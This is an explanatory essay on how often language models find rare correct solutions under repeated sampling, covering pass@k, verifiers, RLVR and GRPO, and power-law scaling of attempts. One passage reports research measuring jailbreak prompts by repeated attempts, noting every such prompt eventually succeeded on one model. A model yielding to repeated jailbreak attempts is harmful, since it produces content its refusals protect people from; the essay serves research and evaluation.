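# Rare solutions in pretrained language models, and what reinforcement learning does with them

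## Language models, repeated attempts and reinforcement learning

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a mathematics problem, it writes out reasoning and an answer. Because the program picks each piece of text partly at random, a second run on the same problem usually gives different reasoning and sometimes a different answer. On a hard problem, thousands of runs may fail before one succeeds. Reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model on its own attempts, can make successful runs far more common. Researchers disagree about whether this training only makes the model produce more often what it already could, or adds something new. Most of the public evidence comes from fairly small models that anyone can download, working on mathematics, code and games.

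### From tokens to trajectories

Language models work in tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. At each position in a text, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. During pretraining, developers adjust the model's parameters on a very large body of text so that the actual next token gets a higher probability. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes the quantity to minimise as the sum over the text of −log P(next token | all earlier tokens). A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model.

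Base models are awkward to use because they can drift off topic. Lambert gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a model from Meta with 405 billion parameters, the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It answered George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order, a law on internet gambling and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, gave the name and the dates of his two terms and stopped. So when a base model fails at a mathematics problem, it may have drifted off topic rather than got the mathematics wrong.

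To get an output, software draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. This goes on until the model emits an end marker or reaches a length limit. One complete output, reasoning included, is a trajectory. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given everything before it:

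P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

Here x is the prompt and y₁ to y_T are the tokens of the output. This product shrinks quickly as the output gets longer. If each of 500 tokens had probability 0.9, the whole trajectory would have probability 0.9⁵⁰⁰, or about 10⁻²³. A model can still solve a problem every time, even though any particular long solution is very improbable, because the same solution can be worded in a huge number of ways. The useful quantity is therefore the total probability of all correct trajectories. This is the success probability p, the chance that one sampled trajectory solves the problem.

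The value of p depends on how one samples. The usual control is temperature, T. The model first computes a raw score zᵢ for each token i, and the software turns the scores into probabilities by

P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Sampling at temperature T = 1 uses the model's own probabilities. Lower temperatures raise the probability of the most likely token, and higher ones bring the probabilities closer together. Two candidate tokens with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 at T = 1 move to about 0.94 and 0.06 at T = 0.5, and to 0.67 and 0.33 at T = 2. Temperature acts on one token at a time, while power sampling applies a similar exponent to whole trajectories. Many experiments also use nucleus sampling, which at each step keeps only the most likely tokens, up to a combined probability of, say, 0.95.

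### Counting successes with pass@k

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. For p = 1/10,000, a hundred attempts give about a 1% chance of at least one success, and ten thousand give about 63%. The model's pass@k on a set of problems is the average of this chance over the set, so pass@1 is ordinary accuracy.

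Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) made the measure familiar in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. They tested Codex, a GPT model further trained on public code from GitHub, on HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems that they wrote by hand. A single sample from the 12-billion-parameter Codex solves one of these problems with probability 0.9, another with probability 0.17 and a third with probability 0.005. A hundred attempts make success practically certain on the first two and raise its probability to about 39% on the third. Over the whole set, Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample each and 70.2% with a hundred.

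How much extra attempts help depends on how a model's chance of success varies across problems, which accuracy alone doesn't show. Suppose one model has a 10% chance of solving each problem on any attempt, while another always solves a tenth of the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 10%, but at k = 100 the first solves nearly every problem and the second still solves a tenth. A model that scores higher than another at one value of k can therefore score lower at a different value.

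Nobody can read p off a model directly, so pass@k has to come from samples. One could draw exactly k of them and see whether any is right, but the result would be very noisy. Chen and colleagues instead drew a larger number n of samples per problem (200 in their case), counted the number c that were correct, and computed

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k samples that contain no correct one.

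Suppose that 3 of 200 samples are correct and k = 50. A random group of 50 misses all three correct samples with probability (150/200) × (149/199) × (148/198), or about 0.42, so the estimate of pass@50 is about 0.58. Putting the observed rate, 3/200, into the formula 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ gives 0.53. Chen and colleagues show that this second method is biased. Its estimates are too low on average because (1 − p)ᵏ is a convex function of p, so errors in the estimate of p do not cancel. When c = 0, the unbiased estimator gives zero for every k, even though p may be above zero. For example, a problem with p = 0.01 produces 200 failures in a row about 13% of the time.

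The best sampling temperature depends on the number of attempts. For a Codex model with 679 million parameters, it was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. A higher temperature moves samples away from the likeliest answer, which hurts a single attempt but helps across a hundred, because the attempts differ more and only one has to succeed.

### Verifiers and training on them

All of this depends on checking which samples are right, and a program that does this is called a verifier. For code, the verifier is usually a set of unit tests, which run the sampled code on chosen inputs and check the outputs. HumanEval has an average of 7.7 tests per problem. For mathematics, the verifier usually compares the final answer with a known one. This is a weaker check, because a trajectory can reach the right answer through wrong reasoning. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning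 Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that such lucky guesses become a bigger problem as k grows, while a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) also uses a verifier, in this case to train the model. The model attempts a problem, the verifier marks the attempts, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make attempts with high marks more likely. With a reward of 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for any other, the expected reward on a problem equals p. RLVR therefore directly optimizes pass@1, and its objective has no term for pass@k at larger k.

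The name RLVR comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), which applied the method to roughly 30,000 prompts containing school and competition mathematics and instructions that a program could check. The idea is older, and *Tulu 3* presents RLVR as a simplified form of existing methods for bootstrapping a model's reasoning from its own outputs. RLVR's objective is the verifier's reward minus a penalty of β times the KL divergence between the model in training and the model it started from.

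KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution, P, is from another, Q. It is the sum of P × log(P/Q) over all outcomes, and it is zero when the two distributions are the same. The natural logarithm gives the result in nats, and the base-2 logarithm gives it in bits. If a model solved a problem once in 10,000 attempts, and training removed all its incorrect trajectories but kept the relative probabilities of the correct ones, the new model's divergence from the old one on that problem would be ln 10,000, or about 9.2 nats (13.3 bits).

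Much of the work on RLVR uses an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced. The standard algorithm before it, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO does without this network. It samples a group of attempts at the same problem and uses the group's average reward as the expectation. Each attempt i then gets an advantage

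Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

When the reward comes only at the end of an attempt, every token in the attempt receives this same advantage, including tokens that did not affect the outcome. The update raises the tokens' probabilities if the advantage is positive and lowers them if it is negative. A clipping rule removes the incentive to move a token's probability very far in one step.

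*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used groups of 16 attempts. If one attempt in such a group is correct and fifteen are wrong, the correct one has an advantage of about 3.87 and each wrong one has an advantage of about −0.26. If eight are correct and eight are wrong, each correct attempt has an advantage of 1 and each wrong one has an advantage of −1.

If all sixteen attempts are wrong, or all sixteen are right, each reward equals the average, so the numerator of every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem in that round. The standard deviation is also zero, so *AgentMath* (2025) adds a small constant to it to make the advantage zero instead of 0/0. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) keeps only groups with at least one correct and one incorrect attempt. A KL penalty, if there is one, still affects the model, though both of these papers leave it out to encourage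 exploration. Sixteen wrong attempts can also receive different rewards if the reward depends on more than correctness. Guo and colleagues, for example, gave equal weight to correctness and to putting the reasoning and the answer inside the proper tags.

Distillation is the main alternative to RLVR for teaching a model to reason. Developers train a student model on text written by a stronger teacher model. In a stricter version, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each token. Distillation thus exposes the student to solutions it might never have sampled, whereas RLVR trains a model only on its own trajectories.

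### Two questions and a short history

We need to explain how a pretrained model can be capable of a correct solution that it almost never produces. Being capable has to mean more than having a nonzero chance of success, because, as Yue and colleagues note, even drawing tokens uniformly at random would eventually produce a correct solution, given an astronomical number of attempts. A laboratory can run ten thousand attempts, and random tokens would almost certainly fail in all of them. If a model succeeds once in ten thousand attempts, pretraining must have made the solution far more likely than it would be under random sampling, while leaving almost all of the probability on failures.

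The other question is whether reinforcement learning creates new behaviour or only reweights, changing the probabilities of behaviour that the starting model already showed at some observable rate. GRPO can reward only what the model samples, which suggests that it reweights. But training runs for thousands of steps, and each step changes what the model samples in the next, so behaviour that was out of reach at the start could come into reach during training. It would then be fair to say that training had created that behaviour.

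Chen and colleagues took pass@k from earlier work on generating code and used it in 2021 to show how much a model could do with many attempts. In February 2024, *DeepSeekMath* included a short subsection comparing a 7-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning on two sets of mathematics problems. Training raised accuracy under majority voting, where the most common answer among k samples counts, but it did not raise pass@k. The paper interpreted this as a sign that the gain came from promoting correct responses already among the model's likely outputs rather than from better fundamental abilities. DeepSeek-R1 followed in January 2025. Guo and colleagues applied GRPO directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters, and its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. They wrote that reasoning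 strategies developed by themselves during training, but also credited pretraining with supplying the candidate solutions from which reinforcement learning could select. The dispute intensified in April 2025, when Yue and colleagues reported that base models overtake their RL-trained versions when k is large.

The debate was still going in July 2026, when Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) set out the competing positions in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. They contrast the view of Yue and colleagues with that of Yuan and colleagues, who argued in 2025 that reinforcement learning composes skills from pretraining into new ones. That same year, Sun and colleagues saw abrupt breakthroughs on some problems and complete failure on others. Shen and colleagues also explain how to divide a fixed computing budget depending on whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities.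 More should go to pretraining if reinforcement learning mostly sharpens existing abilities, and more to reinforcement learning if it can discover new ones.

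## What it means for a solution to be present in a model

To tell whether training added a solution or only made it more frequent, we need a test for whether the starting model already had it. A probability above zero is not enough, since the model also gives random sequences of tokens a probability above zero.

### Why a nonzero probability proves nothing

Softmax, the function that turns a model's scores into token probabilities, uses exponentials, which are never zero, so every string has some probability. A generator that picks each token uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 produces any given 500-token answer with probability (1/50,000)⁵⁰⁰, or about 10⁻²³⁵⁰. Even if 10¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of that length were correct, its chance of producing one of them would be about 10⁻¹³⁵⁰.

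In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue formally that reinforcement learning cannot find anything new. If a model gives a correct output a probability of exactly zero, RLVR can never raise it, because the model never samples the output and so never gets a reward for it. They acknowledge that softmax rules out exact zeros. Their proof also assumes that an output's probability stays at zero unless the model samples that output. But all outputs of a neural network depend on the same parameters, so rewarding one trajectory can make another more likely even if the model has never produced it.

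Wu and colleagues extend the argument to outputs that are merely very improbable. They calculate that penalties on wrong outputs can raise the probability of an unsampled correct one by a factor of at most exp(2ηTK), where η is the step size, T the output's length and K the number of updates. They treat any finite factor as negligible when the starting probability is small enough. But with η = 0.001, a thousand tokens and a thousand updates, the factor is e²⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁸⁶⁸, so the bound rules out very little.

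Sampling software, however, does set some probabilities to exactly zero. Wu and colleagues and Yue and colleagues both test models at temperature 0.6 with nucleus sampling at 0.95. Suppose a solution depends on a token with probability 0.1, and the only alternative has probability 0.9. At temperature 0.6, these probabilities become 0.025 and 0.975. The likelier token now exceeds 0.95 by itself, so the software drops the other one and never samples the solution. In their training experiments, Yue and colleagues sampled at temperature 1, where the same token would come up one time in ten.

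### Measuring how rare a success is

For a problem with p = 1/10,000, the first success takes 10,000 attempts on average. Half the time it comes within about 6,930, and one time in twenty it takes more than 30,000.

One can also measure how far the model would have to move to succeed every time. Removing all its incorrect trajectories takes a KL divergence of ln(1/p), or 9.2 nats, and no model that always succeeds can be closer. If q is the starting model's distribution, q_C is the same distribution restricted to correct trajectories, and r is any other distribution over correct trajectories, then

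KL(r ‖ q) = ln(1/p) + KL(r ‖ q_C)

and the last term is never negative. Wu and colleagues show that q_C is also the ideal end point of RLVR as its KL penalty shrinks to zero. Succeeding half the time requires a divergence of only 3.9 nats.

As the success rate falls, the distance grows much more slowly than the expected number of attempts. At a success rate of one in a billion, the distance is 20.7 nats, a little over twice what it is at one in 10,000, but the expected number of attempts is 100,000 times as large. In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) define a coverage coefficient, the largest ratio of a response's probability under the desired model to its probability under the starting model. A finer measure, the coverage profile, records how often the ratio exceeds each size. Because q_C scales up every correct trajectory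 by the same factor, its coefficient is 1/p, or 10,000 at a success rate of one in 10,000. For a simplified class of models, Foster et al. prove that in the worst case any algorithm that learns by sampling needs at least about as many samples as the coefficient, up to a ceiling set by the KL penalty.

To tell whether the model knows anything about a problem, one has to compare p with the success rate of the best guesser that ignores the problem itself. Neither attempts nor distance can show whether it does. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so the best such guesser picks a random number in that range and is right once in 1,000 tries. A model that gets an AIME answer right once in 10,000 attempts is right a tenth as often as this guesser. For a program that must pass a thorough set of unit tests, the same p would be strong evidence of knowledge, because random tokens would practically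 never pass.

Finally, one can set the threshold by the number of samples one can draw, so a claim that a solution is absent means little unless it gives that number. Wu and colleagues calculate that if k samples contain no correct output, p is below about 3/k with 95% confidence. They drew up to 8,192 samples per mathematics problem, which gives a limit of about 3.7 × 10⁻⁴. A solution with p = 1/10,000 lies below that limit, and 8,192 samples would miss it 44% of the time. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) measures changes in a model's "reachable set" with 256 samples per problem, which would miss the same solution about 97% of the time. If all 256 samples fail, that shows only that p is below about 1.2%.

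Pass@k is a gradual version of this threshold. Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, define Cover@τ as the share of problems that a model solves with probability at least τ. They prove that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all values of τ, with weight k(1 − τ)ᵏ⁻¹. At k = 1, all values of τ have equal weight. At k = 10,000, 95% of the weight is on values of τ below 0.0003, so pass@k mostly reflects whether a model ever succeeds rather than how reliably it does so.

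### One string and one method

The success probability can be far larger than the probability of any single correct trajectory. A trajectory's probability follows from its length and its perplexity, the exponential of the average of −ln P(token) over the text. At a perplexity of 1.2, the typical token probability is 1/1.2, or about 0.83, and a 1,000-token trajectory has probability 1.2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁷⁹. The model will almost certainly never write that exact string again, though it may be an ordinary output.

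Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2024), in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*, prove that when a language model generates a long text, the logarithm of the text's perplexity comes close to the average entropy of the token distributions at each step. Entropy is the average of −log P over the possible next tokens. The model therefore nearly always produces a long text that is about as improbable as the model's uncertainty at each step would suggest. Each such text is improbable, but there are so many that the model still produces one of them.

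A coin that lands heads 90% of the time behaves the same way. The most likely sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, with probability 10⁻⁴⁶. Any particular sequence with 100 tails has a probability of only about 10⁻¹⁴¹, but there are so many of them that the coin nearly always gives close to 100 tails. *Locally Typical Sampling* (2022) likewise notes that the set of typical texts often leaves out the most likely one.

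A method is a set of strings, and its probability is the sum of their probabilities. If 10⁷⁵ wordings of a proof each have probability 10⁻⁷⁹, the model produces the proof once in 10,000 attempts on average. Training the model to succeed every time requires a divergence of at least 9.2 nats, while training it to write one particular wording every time requires 182 nats.

Researchers have to decide which strings count as the same method. Wu and colleagues group solutions by final answer. Moussa, Lee and Kumar (2026), in *EliteReplay*, group SQL database queries by syntax tree, so joining two tables and filtering through a nested query count as different strategies. *Rewarding the Rare* (2026) uses a language model to group attempts by their overall idea. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) groups trajectories by a numerical measure of how strongly they are coupled, with adjustable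 sensitivity. At one setting, its groups for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct broadly matched the solution methods labelled by another language model. *The Model Knows Another Way* (2026) clusters a starting model's attempts into five strategies, using the model's internal states before reinforcement learning begins. Fixing the list of strategies in advance prevents researchers from redrawing categories to suit the result, but a list based only on old attempts has no category for a new method.

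The choice of grouping can change the conclusion. Moussa and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B-Base on SQL questions with several reinforcement learning methods. Judged by answers, the results were almost equal within 128 samples: the starting model solved 73.6% of the test questions, their own method, EliteReplay, solved 74.8%, and a rival method, MaxRL, solved 73.7%. But EliteReplay found an average of 9.1 distinct correct strategies per question, while MaxRL found 6.2. EliteReplay also kept 62% of the starting model's correct strategies, compared with 34–39% for MaxRL and the other rivals. Part of this loss is probably due to chance, since a fresh set of 128 samples from the starting model would also miss some of its rarer strategies.

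### What a perplexity comparison can show

Yue and colleagues found that a base model gave low perplexity to answers from its RL-trained version, and concluded that the base model was likely to generate such answers itself. The low perplexity does rule out one kind of novelty, because answers written in a way foreign to the base model would have had high perplexity.

A base model can assign a solution low perplexity and still rarely produce it, because perplexity is an average over tokens and can hide a single very unlikely step. If one decisive token in a 1,000-token solution becomes 10,000 times less likely, the whole solution does too, but its perplexity rises only from 1.20 to 1.21.

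A sequence can have low perplexity and still be extremely rare. For the biased coin, the sequence of all heads has a perplexity of 1.11, below the 1.38 of a typical sequence, yet it almost never occurs. Training that pushes a model towards its most likely tokens would produce low-perplexity answers like this, whether or not the base model would often write them.

High perplexity is just as hard to interpret, because it may reflect style. Wu and colleagues measured smaller models' perplexity on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4, and acknowledge that differences in format contributed to the results. A model may assign low probability to another model's phrasing but often use the same method in its own words. Drawing samples and checking them avoids these problems, because every wording of a method counts towards its total, but this requires many samples when p is small.

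### Hard cases

A lucky guess at a question with four options has p = 0.25, takes four attempts on average and lies only 1.4 nats away, so a solution can look present when the model is doing no better than chance. Dragoi and colleagues give a less obvious example, a set of probability problems whose answers take only 30 different values. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved every problem at least once in 8,192 samples. Picking among the 30 values at random would almost certainly do the same, since the chance of missing any given problem in all 8,192 samples is about 10⁻¹²¹.

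A model can reach a right answer through wrong reasoning, so the probability of a correct answer should be kept separate from the probability of a sound solution. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) uses an 8-billion-parameter model to judge both reasoning and answers, and finds that base models often reach correct answers through flawed reasoning. Yue and colleagues checked solutions by hand. Of the grade-school problems in GSM8K that their base model solved with an accuracy below 5%, 24 out of 25 had at least one sound solution. On AIME 2024, five out of six did, excluding one unclear case. Both findings can be true, since a large sample may contain many flawed solutions and one sound one. However, the AIME count is very small, and an automatic judge can be wrong.

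A model can pass all the numerical tests with a memorised answer. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) gave Qwen models only the beginning of benchmark problems and checked whether they could complete the text and give the answer. The results suggested contamination for both Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, meaning that the problems had probably been in their pretraining data. A model that recalls an answer may have no method for solving a similar problem with different numbers, and researchers can only find out by testing it on new problems.

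A model may also solve a problem by brute force, trying and checking every candidate within one trajectory. If it does this reliably within the length limit, it has a method. When a researcher instead draws 10,000 trajectories and uses a verifier to pick out the correct one, the verifier supplies up to 13.3 bits of information that the model did not have. A solution this rare is useful only to someone who can check answers, because nobody could otherwise tell the correct trajectory from the other 9,999.

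Suppose a model solves a problem once in a billion attempts. Ten thousand attempts would miss the solution 99.999% of the time, and at 1,000 tokens each, one success would take a trillion tokens on average. If the problem is to write a long program, the model is still doing far better than chance. How hard the solution is to find depends on whether one can check partial progress. If it takes nine steps, each with probability 0.1, and a checker can verify each step, finding it takes about 90 single-step attempts on average. Foster and colleagues prove a related result under extra assumptions, in which exploring step by step makes the required computation depend on coverage of single tokens rather than of whole responses.

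### Which claims about new behaviour can be tested

No experiment can show that training made an impossible solution possible, because softmax gives every solution a nonzero probability from the start. Sampling also can't distinguish a solution with p = 10⁻⁹ from one with p = 10⁻¹⁰⁰, since any practical number of samples would almost certainly contain neither.

Claims about a stated number of attempts can be tested. If 8,192 samples from a base model contain no success and the trained model succeeds half the time, training raised p at least 1,300-fold, with 95% confidence. It is reasonable to call this new behaviour relative to 8,192 attempts at those sampling settings, though a larger sample might overturn the claim. Studies with many problems need extra care, because if 500 problems all had p exactly at the 95% limit, about 25 would show no success by chance.

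To show that a method is new, researchers must also be able to recognise it across different wordings and know what the starting model could already do, which is much easier when they control its training data. Even a dramatic change may turn out to be reweighting, in which training changes how often the model uses methods it already had. Moussa and colleagues found that some RL-trained models came to rely on a strategy that the starting model had used rarely, but at an observable rate, so training had made an existing method common.

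## How often rare solutions appear under repeated sampling

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, made the first broad measurement of how many problems language models solve when they get thousands of attempts. The problems came from five sets: grade-school word problems (GSM8K), harder mathematics (MATH), formal proofs in the language Lean (MiniF2F), programming contests (CodeContests) and real software issues from GitHub (SWE-bench Lite). On the first four, they drew 10,000 independent samples per problem and measured the share of problems with at least one correct sample. They call this share "coverage". It is the same as pass@k and different from the coverage coefficient in the previous section.

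Extra attempts helped both weak and strong models. Pythia-160M, a base model with 160 million parameters, solved 0.27% of MATH problems with one attempt and 57% with 10,000, though some of these successes are probably lucky guesses at the final answer. Gemma-2B, another small model, went from 0.02% to 7.1% on CodeContests, where a program has to pass tests. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which was trained further after pretraining, solved 82.9% of MATH problems within 100 attempts and 98.4% within 10,000. On SWE-bench Lite, where each attempt is a long exchange between the model and software tools, Brown and colleagues stopped at 250 attempts. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of those problems with one attempt and 56% with 250, while the best system at the time solved 43% with one attempt.

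The Pythia models were the one clear exception. None of the eight, the largest with 12 billion parameters, solved any CodeContests problem in 10,000 attempts at each. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia's pretraining data contained too little code.

The figures also imply that p varies widely between problems. If Gemma-2B had p = 0.0002 on every CodeContests problem, it would solve about 86% of them within 10,000 attempts each. It solved only 7.1%, so p must be well below 0.0001 on most of the others.

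Faulty tests can distort such counts. Of the 122 CodeContests problems with known Python solutions, 35 had supposedly correct solutions that failed the tests, in some cases because the problem allows several right outputs and the tests accept only one. In SWE-bench Lite, 11.3% of problems had tests that gave different results on different runs of the same code. When a sample has a one in 10,000 chance of being correct, even occasional test errors can hide a real success or create a false one.

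Without a verifier, most of the gain from repeated sampling disappears. A majority vote, for example, cannot select an answer that appears only once in 10,000 samples. On MATH, Brown and colleagues used majority voting and a reward model, a network trained to score answers, to choose among Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers. As the number of samples grew from 100 to 10,000, the best accuracy from these methods rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%, while pass@k rose by more than 15 percentage points.

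### Why the average improves slowly

If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)ᵏ, or about e^(−pk) when p is small, which falls exponentially with k. Across a set of problems, however, Brown and colleagues found that −log(pass@k) usually follows a power law, a × k^(−b), which falls much more slowly. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) traces the difference to the spread of p across problems.

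Suppose that half the problems in a set have p = 0.1 and the other half have p = 0.001:

| Attempts | Solved where p = 0.1 | Solved where p = 0.001 | Solved in the whole set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.1% | 5% |
| 10 | 65% | 1% | 33% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 10% | 55% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 82% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

If every problem had the average p of about 5%, a hundred attempts would solve 99.4% of the set. In the mixed set they solve only 55%, because they solve nearly all of the easy half but few problems in the hard half. With more groups, at p = 0.01, 0.0001 and so on, increasing k begins to solve one harder group after another, so pass@k rises slowly over a very wide range of k.

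For a continuous spread, let f(p) be the density of problems with success probability p. The average failure rate after k attempts is

F(k) = ∫₀¹ (1 − p)ᵏ f(p) dp

Suppose that f(p) is close to C × p^(b−1) when p is small, where C and b are positive constants. For large k, only small values of p matter, because all problems with p above some fixed δ together contribute at most (1 − δ)ᵏ, which shrinks exponentially. For small p, (1 − p)ᵏ is close to e^(−kp). Substituting u = kp then takes a factor of k^(−b) out of the integral:

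F(k) ≈ ∫ C p^(b−1) e^(−kp) dp ≈ C k^(−b) ∫₀^∞ u^(b−1) e^(−u) du = C Γ(b) k^(−b)

Γ is the gamma function, so Γ(b) is a number that depends on b. When F is small, −log(1 − F) is close to F, so −log(pass@k) follows the same power law.

A rougher argument gives the same exponent. After k attempts, the unsolved problems are mostly those with p below about 1/k. Their share of all problems is the integral of f from 0 to 1/k, which is (C/b) × k^(−b). If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, then b = 1, and making ten times as many attempts cuts the number of unsolved problems to a tenth. If b = 0.3, it only halves the number.

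Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse under mild conditions. If pass@k follows the power law, the density near zero must have this form. They tested this account on Pythia models solving 128 MATH problems and on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get a model to answer harmful requests it would normally refuse. The failure rate on each problem or prompt fell exponentially, while the average usually followed a power law. The exception was Llama 3 8B Instruct, whose average failure rate fell faster than any power law. Every jailbreak prompt worked on it within the permitted number of attempts, and it had no cluster of prompts with p near zero.

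A real benchmark has a finite number of problems, so the power law must eventually end. If every problem has some chance of success, eventually only the hardest is left and the failure rate falls exponentially again. A faulty problem can keep the failure rate from reaching zero. In Brown and colleagues' tests, Llama-3-70B-Instruct solved all but one of 128 GSM8K problems at least once in 10,000 attempts, and the answer key for the remaining problem was wrong.

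### Pretraining and the number of attempts

*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) fitted pass@k on GSM8K against the compute used to pretrain Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Its formula for −log(pass@k) includes a constant that more pretraining can't reduce. For a single attempt, the constant is about 2, which would cap accuracy near e⁻², or 14%. With about 100 attempts, the constant is nearly zero and pass@k improves faster with compute. The cap is specific to Pythia and its training data, since Llama-3-8B-Instruct succeeded on at least three-quarters of its attempts for most of the GSM8K problems it was tested on. But the fit suggests that pretraining can keep making solutions more likely after single-attempt accuracy has nearly stopped improving.

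The same study also predicted pass@k from the probability that a model assigns to the benchmark's own worked solutions. That probability is far smaller than p, but the two rise together. This predictor needs no sampling, and its parameters stayed stable even when they were fitted using only models trained with about 100,000 times less compute than the largest one.

Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, asked whether it is better to train a large model and sample it once or train a small model and sample it many times. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND operations, and drawing k samples takes about 2Nk operations per token. A common rule, named after the Chinchilla model, is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. This minimises the training loss for a given amount of training compute but doesn't account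 for the compute used for sampling.

Roberts and colleagues compared 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters on eight simple tasks. One was LAMBADA, in which a model predicts the last word of a passage. A model with 37 million parameters, trained on about 3,100 tokens per parameter, had a pass@k of 49.9% with the roughly 27 samples the budget allowed. The best model trained by the Chinchilla rule had 455 million parameters, so the budget allowed only about two samples, and its pass@k was 27.3%. Small, heavily trained models did better on all eight tasks. After fine-tuning, they still did better on the three tasks that came with training data.

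This doesn't settle the question for hard problems, because the tasks were simple, the winning models drew dozens of samples rather than thousands, and the budget didn't include checking the samples. Brown and colleagues found that the better choice of model depends on the task. With the same sampling compute, Llama-3-8B-Instruct always solved more of GSM8K, MATH and MiniF2F than the 70-billion-parameter version, but the larger model was almost always the better choice on CodeContests. A small model uses less compute per sample, but that doesn't help if its p is so close to zero that no practical number of samples will contain a success.

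### Measuring and predicting small probabilities

The previous section gave about 3/n as the limit on p, with 95% confidence, after n failures in a row. It comes from setting the chance of those failures, (1 − p)ⁿ, to 5% and solving for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If all n samples fail, the 99% upper confidence limit on the success rate is about 4.6/n. Such approximations are poor when n is very small. The exact 95% limit is 53% after four failures and 26% after ten.

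Failures on several problems can be combined into one bound. The probability that a model fails all n attempts at each of m problems is at most e^(−nS), where S is the sum of the m success probabilities. If a model does fail them all, then at 95% confidence S is below about 3/n, and the average success probability is below about 3/(mn). Pythia failed all 10,000 attempts at each of more than a hundred CodeContests problems, so its average success probability on them is below about 3 in a million.

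To predict pass@k beyond the number of samples they have, researchers often plot it on logarithmic axes and extend a straight line. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) identifies two problems with this method. The points on the line come from the same samples, so their errors are correlated, and the early part of the curve may have a different slope from the rest. For example, suppose the true share of unsolved problems is 0.9/k + 0.05/k^0.1. On logarithmic axes, a straight line through the values at k = 1 and k = 10 predicts that 0.03% of problems will remain unsolved after 10,000 attempts, but the true figure is 2%, about sixty times as high.

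Kazdan and colleagues instead fit a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, to the number of successes on each problem. They also spend more of the samples on the problems with the fewest successes, because the hardest problems determine pass@k at large k. On data from Brown and colleagues and from a study of jailbreaks, their estimates came closer to the true values than those of earlier methods, while the straight-line method often predicted pass rates above 100%. The main weakness is that the method assumes the shape of the distribution, and with 10,000 samples per problem, they could not check that shape for probabilities below about 10⁻⁴.

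Another approach is PassUntil, which Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) describe in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*. They sample until r attempts have succeeded and estimate the success probability p as r/K, where K is the total number of attempts. In practice r is 1 or 2, and sampling stops at a limit such as 100,000 attempts. The method uses few samples on easy problems and many on hard ones. With r this small, the estimates are too high on average, because an occasional early success gives a very high estimate. For p = 0.001 and r = 1, the mean of 1/K is about 0.0069, almost seven times the true value. For r = 2, using (r − 1)/(K − 1) instead removes this bias.

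Hu and colleagues used PassUntil to study emergent abilities, which seem to be absent in small models and appear suddenly in larger ones. They trained models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters and found that the small ones, which ordinary tests would score at zero, succeeded at rates of around 10⁻⁵. These rates rose steadily with size. On a set of programming problems, they used the smaller models' results to predict the largest model's score to within 0.05%.

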